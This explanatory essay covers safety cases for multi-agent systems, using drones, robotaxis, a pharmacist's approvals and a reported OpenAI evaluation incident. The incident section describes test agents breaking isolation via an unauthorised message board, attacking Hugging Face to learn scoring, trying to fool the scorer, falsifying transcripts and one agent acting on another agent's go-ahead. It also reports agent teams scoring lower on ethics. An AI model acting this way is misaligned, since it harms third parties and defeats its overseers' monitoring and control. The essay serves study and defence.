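Waymo could give orders to every car in its fleet, but sometimes no single operator controls all the vehicles. Suppose two hospitals, each with its own approval, start flying medicine drones through the same valley. Each fleet's safety case may assume that other aircraft are rare and hold their course.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that a group of software agents can be unsafe even when each agent is safe alone. It defines a group as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. The proof uses two families of numbered agents. Each agent is safe alone, whatever input it receives, but a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when their numbers match.

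The drones could have the same problem with radio channels. Suppose each hospital's drones come in a channel 1 version and a channel 2 version, and drones on the same channel obey each other's landing commands. North Hospital's drones are then safe alongside South Hospital's only when the two hospitals use different channels. A regulator who puts all four versions on a list of approved drones has also allowed both hospitals to fly on the same channel. A list of individually approved drones can't allow both safe pairs without also allowing the unsafe ones, so the regulator has to approve pairs or make a rule about who uses which channel. Checking pairs soon becomes a lot of work, since 50 products make 1,225 pairs and a new version of one product requires 49 new checks.

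The right remedy also depends on why the agents fail together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three kinds of failure:

- In miscoordination, agents share a goal but still fail to cooperate. The two drones that swerved into each other above the ridge are an example.
- In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Two delivery firms' drones race for the only landing pad.
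- In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Two pharmacies' pricing programs keep the price of antivenom high.

A shared rule about dodging fixes the first example but not the landing pad, because each firm gains by arriving first. In the third example, better communication could make things worse. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, including private information, feedback loops, and network effects, where a small change to a few agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group.

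Who can apply a remedy depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Each hospital was in the first tier while only its own drones flew in the valley. When the second fleet arrives, neither hospital can ground all the drones, so the two must agree on who can.

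### When a person's role changes

The San Francisco power cut changed people's roles as well. Police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. A driverless car usually treats an officer as part of the environment, to be avoided like any other pedestrian. But an officer who waves the car through a junction is giving it an order, which the car has to recognise and put ahead of its own plan. Waymo's staff went from confirming single manoeuvres to clearing a whole fleet off the streets. Evidence that they can judge one junction well from a camera image does not show that they can choose where to park hundreds of cars.

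Habit changes roles more slowly, and nobody announces the change. Suppose a clinic's software agent orders medicines and a pharmacist approves each order. In the first week, she spends 40 seconds on each one. After 2,000 correct orders, she spends three seconds. She is still an approver in the scheme of user roles for software agents, and the log shows her approval on every order, but she now does little more than an observer.

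The clinic could measure this by planting mistakes, such as a dose ten times too high, and counting how many she catches before the orders go out. If she caught 18 of 20 in the first month and catches 9 of 20 a year later, the clinic can no longer use the earlier figure in its safety case. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, because a pharmacist who learns to spot absurd doses may still miss a mix-up between two drugs with similar names. If the result is poor, a reminder may help for a week, whereas asking her to check only the unusual orders would give her time to read them properly.

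### Test agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to work separately on assigned tasks in an evaluation of hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

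Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents therefore shared a problem before they could communicate. Cars at dark junctions similarly had a problem in common.

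Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a goal requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one. A lone agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that any of them does so is about 0.1 percent. If the agents share what they find, the group lacks a particular discovery only if all 1,200 agents miss it, which has a probability of

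0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006

so the group will almost certainly have all three. A test of single agents could measure the one-in-a-million chance perfectly and still give no warning of this.

The real group was less efficient. Its members sometimes disrupted each other's work, and they looked for a general way to fool the scorer but never found one. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. But some experiments were possible only in a group, because an agent had to risk failing its own task to get information for the others.

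Agents also influenced one another's decisions. OpenAI describes one agent that judged an action to be unauthorised and paused, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline. Other agents refused to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined the attack, some perhaps only briefly. Testing whether an agent working alone refuses a harmful request would not show how it responds to several hundred other agents.

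The group does not fit neatly among the fleets and swarms that engineers design. It had no central planner, but one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other coordinators became more prominent later, so stopping that agent would probably not have stopped the group.

These figures are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even so, far too many agents were involved for the evaluation to count as a set of independent tests. Running agents in separate environments does not make them independent. The developer has to show that they cannot exchange information, and consider what they will all do if they meet the same problem.

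### What grouping does to language-model agents

Software agents built on language models also behave differently in groups that developers set up deliberately. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that interaction can make known failures more or less common and introduce new ones.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in 1,642 records of groups of AI agents at work, from seven software frameworks. The groups failed between 41 and 86.7 percent of the time, depending on the system. Of the failures counted, 44.2 percent came from the design of the system, 32.3 percent from problems between agents, and 23.5 percent from poor checking of the results. Newer models would probably fail less often. Human experts developed the categories from 150 of the records, but a language model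 labelled most of the 1,642.

How errors spread among agents depends on how the agents are organised. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks. In independent groups, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. In centralised groups, one agent divided up the work and checked the results. The paper reports that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times.

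That does not mean 17 times as many failed tasks. The figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. The researchers also compare failure rates directly:

A = (share of tasks the group fails) / (share of tasks a single agent fails)

By this measure, the groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. If a single agent fails 40 percent of its tasks, a group with A = 1.3 fails 52 percent.

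This average combines tasks with very different results. In financial analysis, the average score rose from 0.349 for a single agent to 0.631 for a centralised group. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, it fell from 0.568 for a single agent to 0.170 for an independent group. If we treat these scores as success rates, the error factor A is about 0.57 for financial analysis and about 1.9 for the planning game. A developer therefore cannot use an error factor from one application in the safety case for another.

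Other studies summarised in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) found that groups with a hierarchy coped better with faulty members than groups of equals, and that a moderate number of connections worked best. Too many connections spread errors, while too few keep useful information from spreading.

Groups of agents can also follow their developers' rules less closely than single agents do. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams met the business goals better but scored lower on ethics, which the researchers measured mainly by how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles. With the later Opus 4.5, the difference almost disappeared in two of the three settings.

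| Setting | How far teams scored below single agents on ethics, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Choosing which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the news task, false stories attracted more readers. Single agents usually added fixed rules to filter them out, while teams usually did not. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to the way teams divide work. An agent instructed only to predict views has no reason to consider whether a story is true. Reviewers did not reliably solve the problem. In one run, an agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced one itself.

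The researchers mostly found no such gap in OpenAI's GPT models, so not all teams show it. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that letting one agent delegate to another increased compliance with harmful requests in four of six models and reduced it in two, although the delegating agents were also under pressure to finish. A developer who moves from one agent to several, or changes their model, has to test the new group.

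### Writing the category into the safety case

A safety case can state the system's category as an assumption, in measurable terms. "This is a single-agent system" is too vague to check. The table gives more useful versions.

| Assumption | What to measure | What to do if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars rarely need help at the same time | Requests per minute and the longest wait | Stop accepting passengers and have waiting cars clear the junction |
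| The pharmacist checks every order | The share of planted mistakes she catches | Stop counting her approval as a safeguard until the clinic changes her task |
| The test agents cannot exchange information | Unexpected data in any service they share | Pause all of them, keep the records and reassess them as a group |
| No other operator's drones use the valley | Unknown drones detected each week | Suspend flights until the operators agree on rules |

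Runtime verification can check some of these automatically. The fleet's computers can count requests but no single car can, so the monitor has to run where it can receive data from the whole fleet.

The developer should also give a reason for each limit. If Waymo based an alarm on its busiest ordinary day, the alarm might sound only after the backlog had started growing. A lower limit would give more warning but cause more false alarms. The right limit depends on the size of the fleet and the number of staff, so the developer should review it whenever either changes.

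*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that information about what a system's components do together has to reach someone who can act on it. One team at OpenAI observed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. They had the affected service rebuilt, which also erased the message board, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. The rebuild had fixed the immediate fault, but nobody had confirmed that the agents were isolated again.

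OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation of its test environments and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in training and evaluations that involve tool use. It is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because staff must pause if they are still unsure. But software can do a lot in half an hour. At their average rate in July, the agents exchanged about 290 messages and files in that time.

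OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made that estimate after studying the incident, so the monitor may do worse with unfamiliar behaviour. Monitors also depend on accurate records, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers examined. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

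Pausing a system can also cause harm. OpenAI could stop its test agents without endangering anyone, but a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance. The developer therefore has to assure the response to a failed assumption as carefully as normal operation. For Waymo, that means showing that several hundred cars can park at about the same time without filling the streets that emergency vehicles need.

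Reassessment is hardest when no single organisation controls all the agents. If the two hospitals in the valley have an agreement, they can share flight data, test their fleets together and name someone who can ground both fleets. If drones with unknown owners keep appearing, a hospital can only change its own operation. It could fly fewer drones, equip them to avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position, or send the antivenom by road.
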